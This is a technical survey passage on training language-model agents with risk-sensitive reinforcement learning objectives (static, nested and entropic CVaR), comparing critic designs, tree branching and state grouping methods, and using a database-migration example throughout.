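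For average returns, the rule worked well where a simulator could copy states exactly. In 9 of 13 control environments, a version of it gave a more accurate gradient than uniform branching or branching where the policy was most uncertain. The other four environments had either very few actions or sparse or uneven rewards. In the word-guessing game Wordle, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the rule reached a final win rate of 85.0 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for uncertainty-based branching and 79.0 per cent for GRPO. Each method had only two training runs, so the gap between the two branching rules may be noise.

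### Shortcuts that distort the tail

Some methods save computation by exploring only the promising parts of a tree. *TSR*, by Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026), uses search to produce better training episodes. In its beam search, the agent tries four candidate actions in total at each turn, scores the results, and keeps the two best partial episodes. With Qwen2.5-3B, this raised success from 48.7 to 60.7 per cent on FrozenLake, a game about crossing slippery ice, and from 70.3 to 85.3 per cent on WebShop, a simulated online shop. On FrozenLake, it used twice as many rollouts as the baseline, but ordinary sampling with four times as many rollouts reached only 49.8 per cent.

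These episodes are useful for learning to succeed, but they can't be used to estimate risk because they were selected for success. A simpler version of TSR runs 32 complete episodes and keeps the best 16. If one episode in ten fails, about three of the 32 do, and the selection removes them all. At α = 0.2, the remaining episodes have a CVaR of 1, while the agent's true CVaR is 0.5. On slippery ice, search also selects for lucky outcomes, which a deployed agent can't do.

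*Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PATR, a method that expands promising partial episodes. For coding tasks, PATR starts with four episodes and scores each one every 13 turns. It samples two continuations of each high-scoring episode and stops episodes that score far below the median or repeat an action six times. The stopped episodes stay in the training group. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the best version of PATR solved 27.2 per cent, against 22.2 per cent for GRPO. Leaving out the stopped episodes reduced PATR's result to 25.8 per cent.

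PATR's allocation is backwards for a tail estimate, because additional continuations would be most informative for partial episodes that are going badly. Stopping those episodes also hides whether the agent would have recovered. One could instead expand the episodes that look dangerous, provided that each return is weighted by how often the agent reaches the state from which the continuation was sampled.

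Another way to save computation is to finish the episode with a policy that runs faster than the agent. In *ProAct*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter model took three to six seconds for one step of a game. Their MC-Critic, which has no trained parameters, therefore finishes games with random moves and averages the returns. In the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, it can play more than 1,000 games in under three seconds. Adding MC-Critic to training raised the average score of an already fine-tuned model from 3,335 to 4,504 in 2048, and from 0.72 to 0.94 boxes placed per level in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

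Random moves can show which 2048 boards have more room left, but random database commands would reveal little about the risks of a competent migration agent, because they would end in disaster from almost every state. The lower tail of outcomes would be equally bad everywhere, so training could not use it to tell dangerous states from safe ones.

### Saving and restoring the environment

All branching depends on returning the environment to an earlier state. In most of Ji and colleagues' tests, the agent searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so restoring its transcript was enough. But a migration agent changes files and data, so a saved state must include the database, the working directory, running programs and any lock that another process holds. If a restored copy lacks the lock, its continuations start from a safer state than the one the agent was in.

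If the environment is deterministic, the system can instead restart it and replay the recorded commands. This takes time but requires no new text from the model. In an environment with random replies, the same commands may lead to a different state.

The system should also give each continuation fresh randomness. Suppose instead that the saved copy includes the environment's random-number generator, and the agent's next command fails one time in ten. If the agent always issues that command, either all eight continuations from a copy will succeed or all eight will fail. Averaged over many such states, the mean return is still correct at 0.9, but each state's estimated CVaR is either 0 or 1, and these estimates also average 0.9 instead of the true 0.5.

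Live services usually cannot be rewound. An agent cannot unsend an email, and other people may change a shared document between one continuation and the next. A simulated copy of the service can be rewound, but it contains only the failures its designers thought to include. Branching is needed only during training, because the deployed agent acts based on its transcript and never has to return to an earlier state.

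### States that recur across episodes

Grouping recurring states needs no restoring, because it uses only ordinary episodes. In *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) call their version GiGPO. It works as follows:

1. Run a group of episodes from the same starting state.
2. Find every environment state that occurs more than once, in different episodes or within one.
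3. For each such state, collect the actions the agent took there and the discounted reward that followed each one.
4. Compare those rewards with their average, and add the result to the usual GRPO advantage for the episode.

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO with groups of eight on WebShop and on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. Without scaling by the standard deviation, success rates rose as follows:

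| Model and task | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ALFWorld | 72.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, WebShop | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ALFWorld | 77.6% | 90.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WebShop | 66.1% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations took about half a second of a six-minute training step. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35 per cent of the state groups contained only one visit.

Many of those repeated visits came from agents returning to the same state within an episode. Early in training, more than a fifth of the groups had ten or more members, although only eight episodes were running, so the returns in those groups could not all be independent. Suppose one episode visits a page twelve times and then fails, while the other seven visit it once and succeed. Counting every visit gives 12 failures out of 19 and a conditional CVaR of 0 at α = 0.2. Counting only the first visit in each episode gives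 one failure out of eight and a CVaR of 0.375.

As the agent improved, most groups settled at six to eight members, because the episodes followed similar paths. That would be enough for a crude tail estimate in common states, but the states where caution matters most are visited least. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO.

Matching can also join situations that only look the same. Suppose the agent sees the same error message in every episode but made a backup earlier in half of them. The migration always succeeds with the backup and fails one time in five without it, so the conditional CVaRs are 1 with the backup and 0 without it. Pooling all the episodes gives a 10 per cent failure rate and a CVaR of 0.5, which is wrong for both situations. To prevent this, the matching rule has to include whatever in the history affects the outcome, but including more of the history leaves fewer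 matches.

Free text almost never repeats word for word, so *STAPO*, by Qi, Liang and colleagues (2026), which builds on GiGPO, groups free-text observations by similarity and requires exact matches only for structured ones. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, it reached 92.2 per cent on ALFWorld and 69.0 per cent on WebShop, compared with 86.7 and 65.0 for the version of GiGPO that scales by the standard deviation. But STAPO also adds rewards and penalties at turns where the model seems to neglect its goal and history, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from similarity matching.

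Text similarity can be a poor guide to risk. In the Prisma accident, only the database address made the command destructive. A similarity measure would rate two transcripts that differ only in that address as almost identical.

### Branches within branches

Sampling one layer of continuations from a state gives the state's conditional return distribution, and therefore its conditional CVaR. Nested CVaR requires sampling several next states, estimating the risk-to-go of each from its own continuations, and then taking the CVaR of those estimates.

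Sampling K next states from every state over T turns produces Kᵀ complete paths. For thirty turns, that is about a billion paths with K = 2 and about 10²⁷ with K = 8.

Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, train agents on objectives of this nested kind. Their framework covers convex risk measures, a broad class that includes CVaR and the entropic measure. They use an actor-critic method, in which neural networks learn how to act and how to value states, rather than relying on a complete tree. They applied it to trading, hedging financial options and steering a robot around obstacles, where one simulated step takes far less compute than a language model's turn.

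A fitted function for the risk-to-go would reduce the computation for a language-model agent too. From each state on a trunk, the system could sample eight possible next states, look up their fitted values and take the CVaR. Each sample would last one turn instead of running to the end of the task. A thirty-turn trunk would then need 240 extra turns, equivalent to eight episodes, compared with about 120 episodes for full continuations from every turn. The system would still have to save and restore each state, and eight samples would usually miss a reply that occurs one time in a hundred, however accurate the fitted function was.

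## What a critic has to predict for each risk objective

A fitted critic can replace sampled continuations only if it predicts the quantity that the objective uses. An agent can miss the best plan under both static CVaR and nested CVaR if it chooses the action with the best conditional CVaR. This can happen even if the critic predicts the conditional return distribution for every available action without error.

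### Choosing the action with the best conditional CVaR

Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, trace the recipe to Dabney and colleagues (2018). The critic learns each distribution assuming that the agent will follow the same rule in later states. Lim and Malik prove by counterexample that the recipe can fail. The examples below restate two of their small decision problems as migrations.

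A finished job returns 1, a ruined job 0 and an abandoned job 0.05. A warning appears in 30 per cent of episodes. If the agent continues after a warning, it ruins the job with probability 0.3. Without a warning, the job always succeeds. Again, α = 0.2.

In the late-exit problem, the agent can abandon the job only after a warning. If it continues after the warning, 30 per cent of those episodes are ruined, so the conditional CVaR of continuing is 0. Abandoning gives 0.05, so an agent that follows the recipe abandons. As a result, 30 per cent of all episodes end at 0.05, and the static CVaR, measured from the prompt, is 0.05. If the agent continued instead, only 9 per cent of all episodes would be ruined, and the static CVaR would be 0.11/0.2 = 0.55.

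In the early-exit problem, the agent can abandon the job only before starting it. If the agent starts, 9 per cent of episodes end in ruin, so starting has a CVaR of 0.55 and the recipe favours it. Nested CVaR favours abandoning, which is worth 0.05. Starting is worth 0 under nested CVaR because warnings make up the worst fifth of next states and the risk-to-go after a warning is 0.

The recipe fails on each problem under only one objective. If a coin toss decides which problem the agent faces, the recipe fails under both objectives. It achieves a static CVaR of about 0.06 when 0.55 is possible, and a nested CVaR of 0 when 0.05 is possible.

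The error also shows up in experiments. In one of Lim and Malik's tests, the agent chooses three times in a row between a risky reward (mean 1, standard deviation 1) and a safer one (mean 0.8, standard deviation 0.4). Choosing the risky reward every time is best when α is above roughly 0.6, because the variation in independent rewards partly cancels out over an episode. If the last choice is judged on its own, the risky reward is best only when α is above roughly 0.8, so the recipe is too cautious for α between about 0.6 and 0.8. After 30 million training steps on the Atari game Asterix, the recipe gave a lower mean and a lower CVaR than training without risk aversion.

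### The shortfall below the running threshold

For static CVaR with a given threshold b, the agent has to minimise the average shortfall of the final return below b. Write c for the running threshold, which is b minus the reward already earned. The quantity to predict in state s is then

W(s, c) = E[ (c − remaining return)+ | s, c ].

*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) defines this value for every pair of state and threshold. The value is an average, so a scalar critic can predict it. At every turn, c minus the remaining return equals b − R, so all turns of an episode have the same training target, the episode's final shortfall.

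PPO's ordinary critic can be used for static CVaR if the training system caps returns at b, because min(R, b) equals b minus the shortfall below b. The critic then gives each turn its own credit. Suppose the predicted shortfall is 0.5 before a command and 20 after it. At α = 0.2, the signal for that command is (0.5 − 20)/0.2 = −97.5, while the faultless turns before it get a signal near zero.

The same quantity also corrects the agent's choice in the late-exit problem. If the agent plans to press on, the 0.2-quantile of its returns is 1, so b = 1. After a warning, the average shortfall is 0.3 for pressing on and 0.95 for abandoning, so the agent presses on.

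Lim and Malik's algorithm learns a return distribution for each state and action, but uses it only to calculate the shortfall below the running threshold. In their tests, it achieved better CVaR than the recipe on the three-choice task and on trading stock options. Their theory covers only problems in which the best static plan can ignore the reward already earned, and they leave open whether the algorithm always converges even for those problems.

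### One distribution for many thresholds

A critic that predicts the full return distribution can compute the average shortfall below any threshold without retraining. For example, if a state has a one-in-ten chance of a return of −20 and otherwise a return of 10, the average shortfall is 2.4 below a threshold of 4 and 5 below a threshold of 12.

However, the distribution describes what happens under the agent's future choices, and those choices depend on the threshold. The agent in the earlier example copies its last four tables slowly if the running threshold is 2 and in bulk if it is 4. A critic trained only on a threshold of 2 predicts a return of exactly 2, the certain result of slow copying. At a threshold of 4, this prediction implies a shortfall of 2, but the agent would copy in bulk and have an average shortfall of 0.8. The critic must therefore receive the threshold as an input,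 even if it predicts a whole distribution.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025), Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues build a general theory on this idea. They augment the state with a "stock", the reward earned so far plus a chosen initial amount. If the initial amount is −b and rewards are undiscounted, the stock is the negative of the running threshold. Their algorithm works backwards from the end and keeps a return distribution for every pair of state and stock.

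The stock lets this kind of backward planning optimise objectives beyond those that ordinary dynamic programming can handle, such as static CVaR, other average utilities and keeping a total close to a target. Ávila Pires and colleagues give necessary and sufficient conditions on the objective when episodes have a limited length, and sufficient conditions for endless discounted tasks. The theory does not cover nested CVaR, because it is not a function of the distribution of total returns.

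They also trained a neural-network agent, DηN, on small grid worlds and on the Atari game Pong. In Pong, a single trained agent could finish with different scores depending on the initial stock the experimenters gave it. So one network can learn different behaviour for different thresholds, at least in a game where the score is easy to track.

### Finding the threshold

The right b depends on the policy, and the right policy depends on b. *Beyond CVaR*, by Moghimi and Ku, handles this by alternating between the two. *Beyond CVaR* covers spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of CVaRs at different levels, such as half the mean plus half the CVaR at 0.2. Its algorithm repeats two steps:

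1. Read the quantiles of the return distribution at the start and use them to build a concave function h, which penalises returns more steeply the further they fall into the tail.
2. Train the agent to maximise the average of h(R), with a critic that receives the state, the reward earned so far and the accumulated discount.

For a fixed h, the second step again maximises the mean of a function of the final return, so a scalar critic would be enough. The distribution is useful in the first step because it supplies all the quantiles that h requires.

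Moghimi and Ku prove that the second step converges for a fixed h and that the objective never gets worse from one round to the next, but this does not guarantee the best policy. Suppose the agent in the late-exit problem starts by abandoning the job after every warning. Its 0.2-quantile is 0.05, so b = 0.05. Abandoning never falls short of that threshold, while pressing on falls short by 0.015 on average, so the agent keeps abandoning and stays at a CVaR of 0.05 instead of reaching 0.55. Critic-free gradient training can get stuck in the same way, because pressing on slightly more often lowers the agent's static CVaR if it presses on after fewer than about 48 per cent of warnings.

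The experiments compared this method with the recipe on a simulated trading task and on a windy version of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. The first two columns of results are for trading and the last two for the lander:

| Objective | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 | Mean | CVaR, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean return | 1.40 | −1.76 | 32.7 | −24.8 |
| Recipe, α = 0.2 | 0.40 | −0.17 | 18.5 | −18.8 |
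| Static CVaR, α = 0.2 | 0.56 | −0.21 | 22.3 | −13.5 |
| Half mean, half static CVaR | 1.11 | −0.68 | 31.7 | −2.9 |

In trading, the recipe matched the static method in the tail but had a lower mean. In the lander task, the mixed objective had the best tail of the four, but the standard deviations of CVaR across random seeds range from about 15 to 32 points, so the ranking of the four is uncertain.

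A second paper, *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025), combines the same critic with a separately trained policy, as PPO does. On the trading task, the static method again had a higher mean than a version of the recipe and about the same CVaR at 0.2. To check that the risk measure was responsible, Moghimi and Ku changed only that part of one algorithm. Applying the measure afresh in each state made the agent more conservative and lowered its average return.

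### Spreading the shortfall over the turns

One way to avoid the trap is to solve the problem for every threshold and compare the results at the prompt. In the late-exit problem, the best policy for b = 0.05 gives a value of 0.05 and the best policy for b = 1 gives 1 − 0.09/0.2 = 0.55, so the comparison selects b = 1.

*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) does this with a scalar value for each pair of state and threshold. The paper first fixes a weakness of Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, which gives the agent no reward until the end. In discounted tasks that never end, repeated updates of the value function are then guaranteed to reach the right answer only from a carefully restricted set of starting points. The only bounded function that the updates leave unchanged is zero everywhere, so it can't be used to tell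 which action is better.

Their alternative pays the agent at each turn for reducing its current shortfall:

turn reward = c+ − (c − r)+.

Without discounting, this is the step reward that *Return Capping* uses, so Muni and colleagues' analysis also helps justify that practical method.

They prove that, with discounting, updates converge to the correct values from any bounded starting point. Thresholds are continuous, so the algorithm uses a grid and calculates upper and lower bounds on the best CVaR. The error is guaranteed to be at most γ/(1 − γ) times the grid spacing, divided by α, where γ is the discount factor. For γ = 0.99, α = 0.05 and a spacing of 0.01, this limit is about 20 points, so the guarantee can be very loose even on a fine grid.

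Each observed turn can update the values for all thresholds, because the turn's reward determines how every threshold would have changed, so a single training run covers all risk levels. This reuse relies on Q-learning, which can learn about choices the agent did not make. PPO and GRPO train mainly on the agent's recent behaviour, and an episode run with a threshold of 4 does not show how the agent would have acted with a threshold of 8.

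Muni and colleagues tested the method only on a small grid, where a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. For small α, the method achieved a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy, and the robot took a longer route with fewer craters. The theory does not depend on the grid, but they have not yet tested the method with neural networks.

### What a distribution adds for static CVaR

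A distributional critic may still make training more efficient. Yu, Xiao and Ying (2024), in *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*, derive the gradient of static CVaR from the return distributions of states and actions. Their algorithm represents each distribution by probabilities on a fixed set of returns. They prove that it reaches points where the gradient of this approximate objective is close to zero. On a small grid world with a cliff, it found optimal policies in far fewer episodes than a method that estimates the gradient directly from sampled episodes. This supports using a critic, but the comparison does not include a scalar critic of the shortfall, which might have needed equally few episodes.

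The distribution also makes a static plan easier to inspect. *Beyond CVaR* shows how to compute the effective risk level in any state from the share of its continuations that fall below the running threshold, with a correction for ties. In one worked example, a level of 0.4 at the start becomes 0.5 in one of the two possible next states and 0.25 in the other. An operator could use these levels to find states where a static objective gives the agent almost no reason to be cautious.

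### An exponential average for entropic risk

For entropic risk, the critic has to predict the average of exp(−β × remaining return). With β = 0.1, this average is 1.07 in the clean state of the first migration example and 3.88 in the tangled one. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −β gives the risk-to-go, which is −0.68 and −13.55 respectively. The reward already earned multiplies the average for every action by the same factor, so the agent can ignore it when choosing an action and doesn't need a running threshold.

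A scalar critic is again enough, but its targets vary widely in size. In the clean state, a single return gives a target of either 0.37 or 7.39, and the gap grows exponentially as β increases. A critic trained on limited data will then tend to miss the rare large targets that determine the average.

### Risk-to-go for nested CVaR

For nested CVaR, the critic's target in each state s is the risk-to-go V(s), which is the CVaR of r + V(s′), where r is the reward for the next turn and s′ is the next state. A critic that predicts the distribution of final returns predicts a different quantity. In the early-exit problem, a perfect critic of this kind predicts a 9 per cent chance of ruin at the start, which gives a CVaR of 0.55, but the risk-to-go of starting is 0. To compute the risk-to-go from the predicted distribution, the system would have to find the possible next states and work backwards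 through them.

The critic can instead learn V directly by recursion, just as PPO's critic can learn a mean from the next state's predicted mean. The training target r + V(s′) from a single turn is right on average for a mean but not for CVaR, because CVaR depends on where that target ranks among the other possible targets, and a single turn gives only one. Nested simulation solves this by sampling many next states from each state, which takes a lot of computation.

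### Learning a tail mean from single transitions

In *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea avoid the extra sampling by choosing a suitable loss function. A quantity is elicitable if some loss is lowest on average exactly when the prediction equals that quantity. Squared error works for the mean, and a tilted absolute error works for a quantile. No loss works for CVaR alone, but some losses work for CVaR and the α-quantile together, a property called conditional elicitability.

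The reason is already present in the threshold formula for CVaR. Let Y = r + V(s′), let q be the predicted α-quantile of Y and m its predicted tail mean, and define

D = q − (q − Y)+/α.

If q is correct, the average of D is the CVaR, so learning m becomes a matter of learning a mean. Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea work with costs. Translated into returns, and without a term that does not affect the predictions, the loss that they use is

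log(C − m) + (m − D)/(C − m),

where C is a constant larger than any possible return in absolute value. The loss falls as the average of D rises, so training moves q towards the threshold that maximises it, which is the maximisation that defines CVaR. For a given q, the best m is the average of D.

In the clean state, where Y is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise, the correct quantile at α = 0.2 is 10. A good transition gives D = 10, and a disaster gives D = 10 − 30/0.2 = −140. The average is 9 − 14 = −5, which is the correct CVaR. The signal is noisy because about nine transitions in ten push m toward 10, and the rest have to pull it down to −5.

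Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea train two networks. One predicts the quantile, and the other predicts how far the quantile lies above the tail mean, a distance that must not be negative. They compute the targets with a copy of the critic that they update only occasionally. They take all their data from complete episodes, with no extra transitions. They prove that large enough networks can represent the nested risk to any desired accuracy, and test the method on simulated trading and on portfolios with simulated and real prices.

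This is consistent with the result that no fixed number of returns gives an unbiased estimate of a state's conditional CVaR, because the loss is correct on average over many transitions from the same state. When states do not recur, the network has to pool transitions from states it treats as similar. If it memorised every transcript, it would treat the single value observed in each state as certain, and the recursion would again produce static CVaR at the prompt.

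Random errors in the next states' values also tend to make the estimate too pessimistic, as they do in nested sampling, and this bias can accumulate over thirty turns. The proof that a sufficiently large network can represent the answer does not show that training will find it.

The same loss can also train a critic for conditional CVaR if Y is the whole remaining return instead of the next reward plus the next state's value. In that case, m is the state's conditional CVaR. At a fixed α, even the agent that reassesses its risk at every turn can therefore use a critic that predicts two numbers instead of a full distribution.

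### A test over 252 steps

*Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Zhang and Godin, applies this kind of critic to a longer task. The agent has sold an option on four bank stocks and adjusts its holdings daily for a year (252 steps). Zhang and Godin tested values of α between 0.01 and 0.075 and six versions of the loss.

Zhang and Godin found that training was unstable or diverged unless they shifted the values. Risk accumulates over the steps, so the predicted values become large, and the loss is flat at large values. In the logarithmic version, the curvature around the correct m is 1/(C − m)², so it falls a hundredfold when C − m grows from 10 to 100. To shift the values, Zhang and Godin divided the year into blocks, trained the last block first and subtracted a constant from the values passed to each earlier block. This does not change the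 optimal policy, because adding a constant to every outcome does not change which action is best. In a migration task with returns between −20 and 10, nested CVaR must also stay in that range, so this problem should be milder.

The logarithmic loss and a similar one based on a fractional power gave the most accurate estimates when the tail had enough samples. Losses that level off for extreme values were more stable at the most extreme risk levels, where tail samples were scarce.

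The agents differed as the theory predicts. The static-CVaR agent had the lowest risk over the full year. The nested-CVaR agent had consistently lower risk over shorter horizons, and its risk fell as expiry approached, while the static agent's risk rose. This supports nested training when someone will judge the agent partway through a task. However, the state here is a short list of prices and market variables, while a critic for a language-model agent has to extract the same kind of information from a transcript.

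### From risk-to-go to a better policy

Once the critic has learned q and V, each turn gets the weight

−(q(s) − r − V(s′))+ / α.

This weight has the same form as the static CVaR weight, −(b − R)+/α, but the state's own quantile replaces the episode's threshold, and the next state's risk-to-go replaces the final return. An action that leads to an unusually dangerous next state therefore gets a negative weight even if the episode later ends well.

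The weight can be zero where caution matters most. If the late-exit agent presses on after more than two thirds of warnings, more than a fifth of its continuations end in ruin, so the quantile is 0 and no outcome falls below it. The CVaR at that state stays at 0 if the agent presses on slightly more or less often, so there is no signal to stop. A rollout group has the same problem when too many of its episodes fail. Starting with a larger α and lowering it gradually might help.

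Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, derive the exact gradient of the nested value at the prompt, for a whole family of risk measures that includes CVaR. It is an average over episodes in which the imaginary opponent has changed the probabilities of the next states. Their algorithm has three parts:

1. Train a critic to predict the risk-to-go.
2. Use its values to work out the opponent's probabilities, and sample an episode with them.
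3. At each state in that episode, sample several next states to estimate the signal for the action.

The second and third steps require control over the environment. A system can approximate them by branching from saved states, or it can reweight ordinary episodes, but at α = 0.2 the weights can grow by a factor of five at every turn.

Zhang and Godin's simpler update uses ordinary episodes and treats the critic as fixed while the policy changes, so it ignores how that change affects later risk-to-go. But it has an advantage at the locked table. There, the nested value does not fall if the agent does sloppy work in smooth episodes, because the opponent gives those episodes no weight. The exact gradient therefore does not train the agent to do them well. The simpler update trains the agent in every state it visits, including those in smooth episodes.

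### Risk aversion one reward at a time

*On the Global Convergence of Risk-Averse Natural Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) studies an intermediate class called expected conditional risk measures. They apply the risk measure to each turn's reward separately and average the results over the states that the agent reaches:

E[ ρ(r₁ | s₀) + ρ(r₂ | s₁) + … + ρ(r_T | s_{T−1}) ].

These objectives are time-consistent, and the paper extends proofs that policy-gradient training reaches the global optimum to cover them. For CVaR, the critic has to learn a quantile of the next reward in each state and the ordinary mean of the tail-adjusted rewards that follow. Because the recursion between states uses a mean, risk aversion does not compound from one state to the next.

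Suppose a turn has a 1 per cent chance of losing thirty points and no other reward. Its average is −0.3, and its CVaR at α = 0.2 is −1.5. As long as the chance of a loss stays below 20 per cent, the objective multiplies the penalty by five. A designer could get the same effect by changing the reward and keeping ordinary PPO or GRPO.

Expected conditional risk measures also depend on when the reward arrives. If the agent gets its whole return at the end, only the uncertainty in the last turn counts as risk. An agent that destroys the database in turn 28 and gets its score in turn 30 would face no extra penalty, because by turn 29 the outcome is certain. They therefore suit tasks in which the environment penalises damage at once, and few language-model tasks are set up that way.

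### Targets for each objective

With α or β fixed in advance, none of these objectives requires a critic that predicts a full return distribution.

| Objective | Quantity to predict in an intermediate state | Is a critic necessary? | Must it be distributional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Mean remaining return | No, but it gives credit turn by turn | No |
| Static CVaR | Mean shortfall below the running threshold | No, but it gives credit turn by turn | No, if it receives the threshold |
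| Static spectral risk | Mean of h(total return), given the reward so far | No, but it gives credit turn by turn | No, though a distribution at the prompt helps to set h |
| Entropic risk | Mean of exp(−β × remaining return) | No, but it gives credit turn by turn | No |
| Conditional CVaR | Quantile and tail mean of the remaining return | Yes, unless each state has many continuations | No, a quantile and a tail mean are enough |
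| Expected conditional CVaR | Quantile of the next reward, and mean of later tail-adjusted rewards | Usually, to learn the quantile in each state | No |
| Nested CVaR | Quantile and tail mean of next reward plus next risk-to-go | Yes, unless states recur or nested simulation is affordable | No, and a distribution of final returns is not enough |

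## Training critics for language-model agents

Nested CVaR usually requires a critic, and a critic can also assign credit to each turn under static CVaR or the entropic measure. But GRPO became popular largely because critics for language models require a lot of compute and are hard to train. Most of the evidence on whether they are worth training comes from scalar critics trained to raise the mean return.

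### When a scalar critic repays its cost

*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu et al., 2026) compared PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Both methods used the same training objective and differed in how they calculated advantages. The tasks were two simulated control problems, mathematics questions and terminal tasks. In the terminal tasks, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model ran commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests scored the final state of the environment. Episodes averaged 26 to 30 turns, about the length of the database migration.

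The table gives average scores, in per cent, on two terminal benchmarks. The two versions of PPO differ in bootstrapping, which means calculating an advantage from the critic's predictions for later states instead of the episode's actual return.

| Episodes per update | GRPO | PPO, more bootstrapping | PPO, less bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
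| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO led GRPO by up to 5.9 points with the smaller batches, and the two methods tied at 2,048 episodes. PPO with 128 episodes per update did about as well as GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. Pretraining the critic adds about 50 GPU-hours to PPO's total, which is still less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 episodes, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29 per cent less compute.

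The same pattern appeared in mathematics at smaller batch sizes. The best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update, while GRPO beat or tied every version of PPO with 1,024 or more.

Wei and colleagues trained each terminal agent only once, so the gaps between agents could partly reflect luck in training. They also measured only mean reward, and a critic that helps an agent pass more tests may not reduce rare failures, such as deleting a live database table.

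### Noise and bias in the update

Wei and colleagues explain the crossover with two properties of an estimated policy gradient. Its alignment c is the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true gradient, so 1 is perfect. Its noise scale ν is the variance of a single episode's estimate relative to the squared length of the average estimate. With B episodes per update, the expected cosine between the update and the true gradient is approximately

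c / √(1 + ν/B).

A larger batch reduces the noise term ν/B but leaves c unchanged. A critic typically lowers ν, because it removes some of the luck from each episode's return. Bootstrapping from imperfect predictions also lowers c. Suppose a critic-free method has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, and a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. The formula then gives these cosines:

| Episodes per update | Without a critic | With a critic |
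|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 512 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 2,048 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

These numbers are invented, but Wei and colleagues measured real ones in the control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. In HalfCheetah, which simulates a running robot, the formula's median error was 0.003. GRPO's noise scale there rose from 144 for 5-step episodes to 4,032 for 200-step episodes, which helps explain why GRPO needs larger batches on longer tasks.

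A static CVaR objective should raise the noise scale further, since only episodes below the threshold have a shortfall. At α = 0.05, a batch of 2,048 contains about 100 such episodes. If so, a critic would help risk-averse training at batch sizes where it no longer helps ordinary training. However, the critic has to learn the shortfall from the same 100 episodes, so its predictions may be worse and its alignment lower. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

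### Larger critics and critics that reason

*VETTA* (2026) cut a critic down to its first two transformer blocks by removing the other 26. On both ALFWorld and WebShop, agents trained with the small critic succeeded more often than agents trained with the full one. These newer results cast doubt on Shen and colleagues' claim that a critic has to be about as large as the model it trains.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the same fixed model's chances of solving mathematics problems. The larger critics were hardly more accurate, and the error varied widely across ten random seeds at every size.

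Shan and colleagues suspect that the trouble comes from predicting the value in a single pass. A transformer of fixed depth can do only a limited number of sequential steps per pass, and complexity theorists can construct tasks whose values probably need more. But these constructions don't show that a typical agent's states are this hard to evaluate.

GenAC uses a critic that writes out its reasoning before scoring the chance of success from 0 to 10. The critic's prompt states the size and recent success rate of the model under evaluation. During training, the critic's reward is 1 − (outcome − prediction)². This training matters because a strong general model can judge the mathematics but cannot reliably predict what a particular weaker model will do next. With the same prompt, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained eight-billion-parameter critic.

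GenAC's critic picked the best of eight possible next steps 33 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a conventional critic and 12.5 per cent by chance. The gain in the trained model's accuracy was much smaller. It averaged 51.9 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4 per cent with a conventional critic and 50.2 per cent with GRPO. Each GenAC training iteration took about 2.1 times as much compute as a PPO iteration.

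A critic that reasons might detect that a migration command contains the address of the live database. But a whole-number score from 0 to 10 cannot distinguish a failure chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, and the squared-error reward trains the critic to predict a mean. To predict the tail of the outcome distribution, the critic would need a different output and reward. Shan and colleagues trained models with GenAC only on mathematics, but they also tested the critic's predictions on science questions, where its squared error was about half that of a conventional critic.

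### Credit for turns and for tokens

A critic can make one prediction per turn or one per token. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined how a token-level critic's predictions varied in 2,048 episodes of a search agent. In the median episode, differences between turns accounted for 89.5 per cent of the variance in those predictions. The true values may vary differently, but this result is what one would expect if most new information arrives in the environment's replies.

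The MPO method calculates credit in two stages. It first computes an advantage for each turn by comparing the critic's predictions at the starts of successive turns. It then adjusts the advantages of the tokens within each turn while keeping their average fixed.

Suppose a four-token command lowers the predicted return from 7 to −5, and the whole drop comes at the third token, which names the live database. If the turn's advantage is −12, MPO's standard settings give the tokens advantages of −14.3, −14.8, −15.4 and −3.4. The average is still −12, but the fourth token gets a much smaller penalty than the others.

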